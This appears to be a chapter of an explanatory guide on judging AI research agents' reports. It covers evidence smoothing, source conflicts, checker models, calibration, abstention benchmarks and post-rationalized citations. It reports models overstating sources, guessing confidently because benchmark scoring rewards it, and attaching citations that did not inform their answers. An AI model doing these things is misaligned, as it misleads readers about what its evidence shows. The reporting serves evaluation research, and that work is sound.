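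The figures may understate how much the Claude models read. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues could count only the pages that the models fetched separately. Opening pages isn't enough to prevent smoothing. QUEST opened 74% of its cited pages on the same questions and still smoothed heavily, though another model read each page and passed on only the parts relevant to what QUEST was looking for.

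To find out whether reading more would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 questions. In some versions, each model received the full text of every document it had originally cited and couldn't search the web. In some, it also received instructions to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements, avoid combining findings into something stronger, and use conclusive language only when the sources clearly justified it. These are the shares of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

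| Version | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change alone reduced material smoothing modestly, and the two together removed more than half of it. This makes sense because a model can't report a condition it wasn't given and may omit one it was. However, the instructions closely match what SmoothScore rewards, so part of the improvement may come from the models writing to fit the metric.

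Singha Roy and colleagues found that the rewritten conclusions tended to keep their main message, but their own example supports this less clearly. It concerns how an AI model can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows. Luna's original report advised against permanently freezing the important parts of the model, but the rewritten report listed freezing among the suitable methods.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether models recognise that a research question is still open, and supplying the documents changed the results there too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described the question as open in 8% of answers when it searched for itself and in 30% when it was given the papers it had found. Even with the papers supplied, models still overstated how closely they matched the question. Independent checks of six systems rejected 26 of 38 claims that a supplied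 paper was a close match.

### Measuring disagreement between sources

SmoothScore measures how far a conclusion overstates its evidence. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler check of whether the sources disagree about a claim. It splits an answer into small claims, as FActScore does, but compares each claim with every document separately. FActScore gives a claim full credit if any document supports it, even if another contradicts it.

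ConflictScore reports two numbers. One is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side. The other is the average, over all claims, of

contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower numbers are better. Suppose an agent claimed that the woman had six months to appeal, and cited five general council pages that appear to support this and one official guide that gives householders 12 weeks. The claim would count as conflicted, with a ratio of 1/6, or about 0.17. The guide alone settles the matter, but a ratio that low looks like mild disagreement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all sources as equally reliable.

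Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether the documents conflicted in 93.5% of 2,293 test examples. Liu and colleagues then had three models use conflicting documents to write short reports on 100 topics. About half of the claims in the reports had evidence on both sides. Telling the models to hedge barely changed this share, which fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The way the method splits claims could explain this. "Study A found that it works" and "Study B found that it doesn't" are balanced together, but each can count as conflicted when judged separately. SmoothScore avoids this by keeping a conclusion together with its qualifications. It also detects smoothing where no sources disagree, such as when every document supports a claim only under a condition that the report leaves out.

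Showing a model the conflicts can improve its answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it received only general instructions to weigh the evidence. In one case, however, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to a wrong answer after seeing that several documents claimed otherwise.

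In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured balance across whole answers. In August 2025, they put 303 questions, 168 of them on debated issues, to nine AI search tools and research agents. They counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. For every answer, a model also compared each statement with every source the system listed. This comparison shows whether a statement without a good citation has support elsewhere in the list.

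GPT-5's research mode did best on support, with 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported by any listed source. But 54.7% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided, and a reader who checked only the citations would have found few problems in those answers. For Perplexity's research mode, 97.5% of relevant statements were unsupported and 63.1% of answers to debate questions were one-sided. The support ratings came from a model and had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels, and the systems tested have since changed.

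A one-sided answer isn't necessarily smoothed, because sometimes the evidence favours one side. Many of the questions were also loaded, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an answer that only explained why would count as one-sided. But an answer could pass as balanced with a single token objection.

### Looking beyond the cited sources

Some conclusions, such as "research shows that protein A activates protein B", are about a whole field. A reader can't check these from the cited documents alone, because they also depend on what the other studies found.

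Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested how many sources a model needs to check this kind of conclusion. They took 406 molecular biology claims from expert-maintained databases and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether the scientific literature supports each one. With one relevant abstract chosen by experts, the model's answers matched the databases 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from a single search, the match rate fell to 52.2%. The model often judged a claim false because it found no clear support in the abstracts, but a lack of support doesn't show that a claim is false.

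Letting the same model keep searching raised agreement to about 72%. Agreement reached about 78% with Ai and colleagues' own system, which also kept a separate record of each fact it found, its source, and whether it supported or opposed the claim. Most of the improvement therefore came from further searching, and a smaller part from the record. A reader can keep a similar record on paper, with one column for evidence that supports the conclusion and another for evidence that limits or contradicts it.

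### Where errors enter a research agent

Many research agents are teams of smaller agents that pass notes to each other, but a reader sees only the finished report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems as they answered 20 research questions. In each system, a searcher finds pages and condenses them, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

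Hirsch and colleagues compared sentences from each stage with the material that the stage had received. A sentence failed if it contained something that wasn't in that material, relied on material without a citation, or lacked the citations it needed. These are the failure rates:

| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
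| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The systems were fairly reliable when they condensed one page but much less reliable when they combined several. The stages also used different models, so the number of pages may not be the only cause. But TrajectoryKit used the same small model throughout, and its failure rate still rose from 14.9% for single pages to 50.0% for notes.

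Hirsch and colleagues traced the citation failures in the final reports to the orchestrator in 84.7% of cases for AI-Q, 52.6% for MS-Agent and 100% for TrajectoryKit. These shares probably overstate the orchestrator's role, because the tracing worked backward from the final report and stopped at the first stage where it found an error. If the researcher and the orchestrator had both mishandled a sentence, the tracing attributed the error only to the orchestrator.

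Some errors started much earlier. In one case, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator both passed it on without changing it. In another, a researcher's note combined the accounting firm PwC's billion-dollar investment in AI with its share of annual income. The note cited only a press release that doesn't contain the share, although other documents did.

The method's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 76% of 50 test sentences, all from AI-Q.

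Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q, using 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes raised the share of claims with adequate citations from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so these gains of about five points could be due to chance.

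The type of error also affects what a reader should do when a link doesn't support an important premise. About 69% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were citation faults, so the missing fact may well be in another listed source. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were unsupported content, often a precise statistic attached to a page that doesn't contain it. If the premise is a precise number and none of the listed sources has it, the reader should rework the conclusion without it.

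## Using a second model as the checker

Most of the support rates in the last two sections came from checker models. A checker model takes a claim and a passage and outputs whether the passage supports the claim. Many checkers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the program running them counts any score above 0.5 as support.

The verdict depends heavily on which passage the checker receives. A good checker would reject the six-month deadline if given the *Procedural Guide*, but could easily accept it if given Knowsley Council's page.

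Some checkers can read only a few hundred words at a time, so the program cuts a long document into pieces, checks the claim against each piece and keeps the highest score. This fails when the support is in two places, such as when a table gives a time limit and a heading pages earlier gives the kind of application. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested the effect by splitting documents that a checker could have read whole. When a claim's words came from several pieces, splitting changed the result from "supported" to "unsupported" more than 10% of the time on eight of 11 datasets. The opposite change happened less than 5% of the time.

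### Small trained checkers and large prompted ones

Small checkers usually learn from examples of entailment, where one text follows from another. MiniCheck, a well-known family of these models from 2024, includes a seven-billion-parameter version trained on 14,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset and 21,000 written by a larger model. The alternative is to give a large general-purpose model a rubric, meaning written instructions for reaching a verdict, often with a few worked examples.

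Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, compared 12 general-purpose models with MiniCheck on claims from 14 datasets. They also trained a small checker of their own, ClearCheck, partly on 25,200 artificial examples that require combining several facts. These are macro F1 scores out of 100:

| Claims | OpenAI's o1 with nine examples | MiniCheck | ClearCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
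| All | 88.7 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| Scientific claims | 93.2 | 89.8 | 87.5 |
| Claims that combine facts from several documents | 85.3 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Claims about tables and other complex formats | 75.1 | 59.3 | 66.0 |

MiniCheck came close to the large model on scientific claims but fell well behind on claims that took more reasoning. ClearCheck's results suggest that better training examples can close part of that gap. Small checkers matter for jobs that involve enormous numbers of claims, such as scoring a model's output while training it, because Seo and colleagues consider large models impractical there. All of these models are now old, so the overall pattern is more useful than the exact scores.

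A rubric can also cover more than entailment. For *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people rate the citations in 1,000 AI responses. The raters marked a citation down if it was redundant or if the system had found a more credible source and not cited it. Scores from an entailment model correlated at about 0.42 with these ratings. GPT-4o did little better (0.45) when its instructions covered only support, but reached 0.71 when they matched the raters' criteria. The improvement came mostly from changing the instructions, not from using a larger model. An entailment model would give full marks to the 2003 page on appeal deadlines because it doesn't check whether a source is out of date.

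### Accuracy against human labels

Checking is harder and costs more when the checker has to find its own evidence. *DeepFact* compares several such checkers on 621 claims from research reports, counting both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. The two middle columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Cost per claim |
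|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 75% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | Not given |

All but the last used GPT-4.1. SAFE compares claims with short extracts from search results and tends to reject a claim when it finds nothing. GPT-Researcher often accepts a page as evidence when it is merely on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval summarises the documents it finds, then asks follow-up questions about the details the claim depends on.

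About 61% of the claims were supported, so a program that passed every claim would have been more accurate than SAFE without catching any unsupported ones. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to choose a checker.

At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 100 claims costs $116. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the cost to $21. It also lowers the share of unsupported claims caught from about three-quarters to just over half, although *DeepFact* describes the loss of accuracy as minor.

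DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage on the benchmark because experts had revised the labels after reading the verdicts and evidence of AI checkers. In two of the three rounds of revision, the checker was a version of DeepFact-Eval.

Checkers with similar accuracy can also flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo with a MiniCheck model on 14 sets of claims. GPT-4 Turbo's balanced accuracy averaged 76.2%, and MiniCheck's averaged 77.4%. On five of the sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both. On one set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo correctly classified 68% of the supported claims and 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were roughly the reverse.

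All five checkers in that study relied partly on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's words. They also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily. The wrong deadline in the planning answer is the kind of mistake they miss, because its wording closely matches that of official pages.

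### Disputed labels

These scores are reliable only if the human labels are right. Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels by running four large models on their 1,749 claims. If a model disagreed with the label and three model judges approved its reasoning, two people reviewed the case. Of 344 such cases, the reviewers found that the model was wrong in only 68, the label was wrong in 117, and the other 159 were ambiguous. One ambiguous claim, for example, was supported only if the reader knew that the Red Devils are Manchester United.

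Of the claims, 6.7% had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. A perfect checker would disagree with every wrong label. If it matched the labels on half of the ambiguous claims, it would score about 89%, so small differences between checkers near that score may reflect the labels more than the checkers' accuracy. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine models.

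However, this clean-up favours large models. People reviewed a label only if at least one of the four large models disagreed with it, so any wrong label that all four agreed with stayed in the data.

Claims from research reports are even harder to label. In *DeepFact*, PhD-level specialists checked reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden test claims with known answers in the reports, most of them altered to contain an error. The specialists labeled 60.8% of the test claims correctly on their own, and 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing checkers' verdicts and evidence. In the first round, they corrected four-fifths of their mistakes on claims the checker got right, but none on claims the checker also got wrong.

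### Choosing a side when the evidence is mixed

Sources sometimes disagree, and a checker's instructions can include a verdict for that. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models a choice between "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence gathered by human annotators. For 150 of them, the dataset's label was "conflicting". The table shows how often each model chose "supported" or "refuted" anyway:

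| Model | With detailed instructions | With brief instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

The detailed instructions defined "conflicting", told the model not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three examples. The brief instructions only listed the four verdicts with a few words on each.

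One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A panel of three older models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%, although a reader with lung disease would need the qualification more than the verdict.

The models could often identify the conflict when asked about the evidence itself. Xu asked them, in a fresh conversation, to quote any important evidence on each side. GPT-5.6 Terra found evidence on both sides for 29 of the 44 claims where it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The test was not reliable enough to draw conclusions about the other two models.

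Making GPT-5.6 Terra list the evidence before its verdict reduced its rate of wrongly choosing a side from 29.3% to 18.0%. But on claims with one-sided evidence, its rate of wrong "conflicting" verdicts rose from 9% to 20%. A reader may therefore do better to ask for the strongest passage on each side and judge the passages herself.

Voting can also hide a conflict. The panel wrongly chose a side on 28 of the 150 claims. Xu could examine all three votes for 27 of these. In 13 of those 27, two models outvoted a third that had declined to choose a side.

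These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable for this kind of claim. Two people reviewed 20 claims and gave the same label to ten. Each thought a few claims had conflicting evidence, but they didn't pick any of the same ones.

### Larger models, repeated votes and several roles

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested three ways to use more computing power to check a claim: use a larger model, ask the same model five times, or divide the work between roles. They gave each method the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages about other claims, and did not allow searches for more.

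Their multi-role method, called a Tribunal, works as follows:

1. Two models separately propose quotations that support or refute the claim.
2. A program confirms that the quotations are genuine.
3. An auditor model judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing which side it was meant to help.
4. The program turns the accepted quotations into a verdict, or gives no verdict if there aren't any.

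| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, asked once | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, asked once | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Gemma 4 31B, asked once | 157 | 3,909 | 59 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five answers | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal of Qwen 3.5 9B models | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, overruled by the Tribunal when it reaches a verdict | 195 | About 21,000 | 157 |

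The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Asking the small model five times and letting a Tribunal overrule it each gained about three percentage points and used roughly five times as many tokens. These gains are small, since reordering the passages and taking a vote changed whether the result was correct for 8% of claims.

The larger models scored lower mainly because they answered "not enough information" more often. Qwen 27B gave that answer for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B version. When they gave a definite answer, the 27B version was right 81% of the time and the 9B version 75%.

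One claim named two men who received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The small model accepted the claim, which matched the dataset's label, while both larger models answered that there wasn't enough information. A reader couldn't have named the men from that evidence alone, so the larger models were right under the definition of support used here. A model that loses points for this kind of strictness may be the better choice for finding unsupported claims.

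The results also may not apply to the strongest current models. All the models in the experiment ran in compressed form with reasoning switched off, and the instructions were developed with the 9B model.

A quotation can be genuine and still be irrelevant to the claim. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the real evidence and left only passages about other claims, the 9B Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. It refuted "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365.

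He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, report a better result for multiple roles. Two models argue for and against a claim over several rounds, and a third moderates and gives the verdict. This improved accuracy over earlier methods by 3.0% with evidence collected by people and 1.8% with evidence retrieved by a program. But they also trained the moderator on debates about roughly 3,000 other claims, after finding that it struggled without training, so the debate alone doesn't explain the improvement.

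### Leniency and shared errors

A checker could be too lenient if the same model, or a closely related one, wrote the answer. Pavlíček and colleagues review earlier studies in which models preferred their own summaries and gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to theirs. These findings are a reason for suspicion, but preferring a summary is different from passing its unsupported claims. The study on similar mistakes lists checking another model's output as a case it did not test. In SmoothScore, a comparison of judges from three companies showed no sign that OpenAI's judge favoured an OpenAI system.

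Using a checker from a different company avoids the most obvious conflict, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. In the fixed-evidence experiment, Alibaba's Qwen 27B and Google's Gemma 31B each got about 140 of 296 claims wrong. Both models were wrong on 124 claims, compared with the 66 or so expected if their errors had been independent, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those 124.

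Pavlíček and colleagues measure this overlap with

error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

where "observed" is the share of claims that both models get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. The result is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete overlap. It was 0.78 for Qwen 27B and Gemma, but only 0.52 for the two sizes of Qwen. Some of the overlap may come from debatable labels, since both larger models "failed" the bacon claim for the same good reason. Even so, a checker's family name is a poor guide to its independence, and it is better to compare two checkers' mistakes on claims that people have already checked.

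### What a pass is worth

Suppose 20 of the 100 claims in a set of answers are unsupported, and a checker catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. This checker would be slightly better than DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Supported | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Of the 25 flags, 17 (68%) are right. Of the 75 passes, three (4%) are wrong. An evaluator who counted the flags without correcting the total using a sample of human labels would put the share of unsupported claims at 25% instead of 20%.

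The meaning of a pass also depends on how many claims were unsupported to begin with. If *u* is that share, *s* the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then the share of passed claims that are unsupported is

u(1 − s) ÷ [u(1 − s) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

If half of all claims are unsupported, as in some of the research reports described earlier, about 14% of the claims the checker passes are unsupported. If only 5% of all claims are unsupported, that share falls below 1%, but more than two-thirds of the claims it flags are supported.

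The rule for deciding whether a check is worthwhile still applies after a pass, but with a lower chance of error. In the planning example, checking the deadline was worthwhile if the chance of a mistake was above about 0.6%. A pass still leaves a 4% chance, so the woman should read the passage herself. For the fee, the threshold is about 5.6%. A pass lowers the chance of a mistake from 20% to 4%, so she can reasonably skip checking that claim herself.

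Using a second model to check a claim against only the cited page treats "unsupported" as if it meant "wrong". The checker also will not detect errors in the page itself.

The 4% is also an average over easy and hard claims. If the checker catches only half of the unsupported claims that copy their source's wording, as Godbole and Jia found for some kinds of text, a claim with copied wording that passes the check has about a 12% chance of being unsupported.

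Adding a second checker with the same rates and independent errors would cut the 4% to about 0.7%. That is still slightly above the threshold for the deadline, and real checkers share many of their errors.

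## Telling an answer based on evidence from one that only sounds sure

The planning answer gives its deadline as a plain fact, "six months from the date on the council's decision letter". A system could write the same words whether it had read the right page, the wrong page or no page at all.

An answer's wording shows only how sure it sounds, and so does any percentage the model gives when asked. Researchers measure how sure the model itself is in other ways, such as by the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or by how often it gives the same answer to a repeated question. None of these is evidence, which here means the documents the model had and used.

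An answer can sound sure even when the model would give a different one if asked again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. None of these dates looks doubtful on its own, so it becomes apparent that the model is guessing only when the question is repeated.

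Small models are especially bad at reporting their own uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for it, whether or not they are right. The probabilities they assign to words separate right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and adjusts the stated confidence to match. This lowered the calibration error of every model tested, so the internal estimates contained useful information that the stated confidence left out. Chatbot users normally can't see these probabilities or estimates, and the closest substitute available to them is to ask the same question again and compare the answers.

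### Calibration with numbers

Stated confidence is well calibrated if the claims given 90% turn out to be correct 90% of the time, those given 60% are correct 60% of the time, and so on. Suppose a system makes 100 claims about planning law and gives a percentage for each:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct if well calibrated | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 42 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 20 |

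The system's average confidence is 78%, but only 62 of its 100 claims are correct, so it is overconfident by 16 percentage points.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)² over all claims, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. This system scores 0.254, whereas the well-calibrated version would score 0.150. Stating 50% for every claim always scores 0.25, so by this measure the system's percentages are slightly worse than that uninformative answer.

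Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful percentages either. If the system gave 62% for every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the woman couldn't tell which claims to check. To help her choose, the system needs to give correct claims higher percentages than wrong ones.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's stated confidence predicted its success on unsolved mathematics problems. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its percentages had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen conjecture it settled would have a higher percentage than a randomly chosen one it didn't about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random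 numbers. The percentages therefore helped somewhat to rank the problems, but were far from reliable for any one of them.

### How well current models judge themselves

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. The questions covered physical scenarios, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model would have no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. These are some of the Brier scores:

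| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| A human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guessing among four options, stated as 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Flash-Lite gave nearly all of its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident about physical scenarios and the wording of books. So a reader who has learned to trust one model's "90%" can't assume that another model's "90%" is equally reliable.

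The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so these numbers don't rank the models on calibration alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question and still ranked first. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score equals Claude's to three decimal places. The human comparison comes from one person, who had internet access and one minute per question.

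### Wrong answers instead of no answer

Models can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Tests of factual memory ask models short questions without letting them search. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, with 4,326 such questions, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut it to a cleaner set of 1,000 because some of the reference answers were wrong.

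Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test abstention more directly. Their benchmark, run by the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. The benchmark reports two main measures besides accuracy:

net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

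hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions without a fully correct answer

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. GPT-5's rate was 81%. It answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all the questions.

A reader with an answer in front of her would rather know how often the model is right when it does answer. This can be worked out from the published figures, leaving aside partly correct answers:

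| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First edition, November 2025** | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| **Version 1.1, autumn 2026** | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |

Jackson and colleagues class Claude 4.5 Haiku among the more reliable models because of its low hallucination rate. But when it answered, its answers were correct no more often than GPT-5's. It also abstained far more often and answered far fewer questions correctly overall.

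The second pair comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because it dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly, but a reader has more reason to believe the answers it gave.

A model can have a very low hallucination rate because it rarely answers. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. It wasn't among the three models with the highest net scores, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly, and it must have abstained or given partial answers on roughly half or more. In the September 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably declined nearly every question.

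A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict whether it will decline to answer when it doesn't know. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A month earlier, Grok 4.20 had set a record low hallucination rate of 22%, although it scored nine points below the leaders on a general index of ability, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

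All these figures are for models answering from memory. Web search helps, but an answer can still depart from what the search found. The HalluHard benchmark, covered in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, uses conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's overall hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%. On research questions, its rate of faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7%, but the rate of content that the source didn't support was still 29.5%, down from 83.9%.

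### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain confident errors in two stages. The first is pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. If a model can't do the sorting, it will also write errors. In symbols,

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

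where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_sort is its error rate at sorting an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining.

A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V| ÷ |E| is close to zero. If the training text gives no clue to someone's birthday, the model can sort the dates no better than a coin toss would. Its err_sort is then about one half, and nearly every birthday it gives will be wrong. A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

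Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" in such cases. But according to Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than writing "I don't know". Training models to do well on these benchmarks therefore teaches them to guess.

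In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, one of the researchers proposes giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs k points, a model with probability p of being right gains from answering only when

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

When the penalty for a wrong answer is k = 1, as in AA-Omniscience, answering raises a model's expected score if its chance of being right is above 50%. When k = 9, that chance must be above 90%. The test has to state the penalty so that a model can guess when wrong answers lose no points and abstain when they lose many.

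AA-Omniscience offers some support for this explanation. GPT-5 had instructions to abstain when unsure but still answered about half the questions wrong, as one would expect if training had taught it to guess. But Claude 4.1 Opus, from Anthropic, was nearly as accurate (36%) and answered only about 31% of the questions wrong. Both companies faced the same public benchmarks, so their training choices must matter too.

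The argument is also about what models do when they are uncertain, and the deadline mistake may involve no uncertainty. Hundreds of council pages give the general limit of six months. A model trained on them could assign that answer a very high probability, and a penalty for guessing wouldn't stop it from answering. Kalai and colleagues expect errors and half-truths in the training text to raise error rates further, but better scoring can't correct that text.

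### Citations attached afterwards

A link doesn't prove that an answer came from the linked source, because a model can write the answer from memory and then attach a source that fits. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for citations. Others read documents first and write the text and citations together, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that the answer is based on the sources it cites.

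Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also point to a document that the model retrieved and that influenced the statement. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page with that fact. The citation is correct, but the output would look the same whether the model had used the page or produced the answer from its training alone.

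Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model Cohere trained to give cited answers, answer real questions using five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the question again. The model shouldn't cite a passage just because it contains the phrase without any context. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages include only the reruns where the phrase appeared in the answer again.

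Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control with the same passages but without the pasted words. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article was still available.

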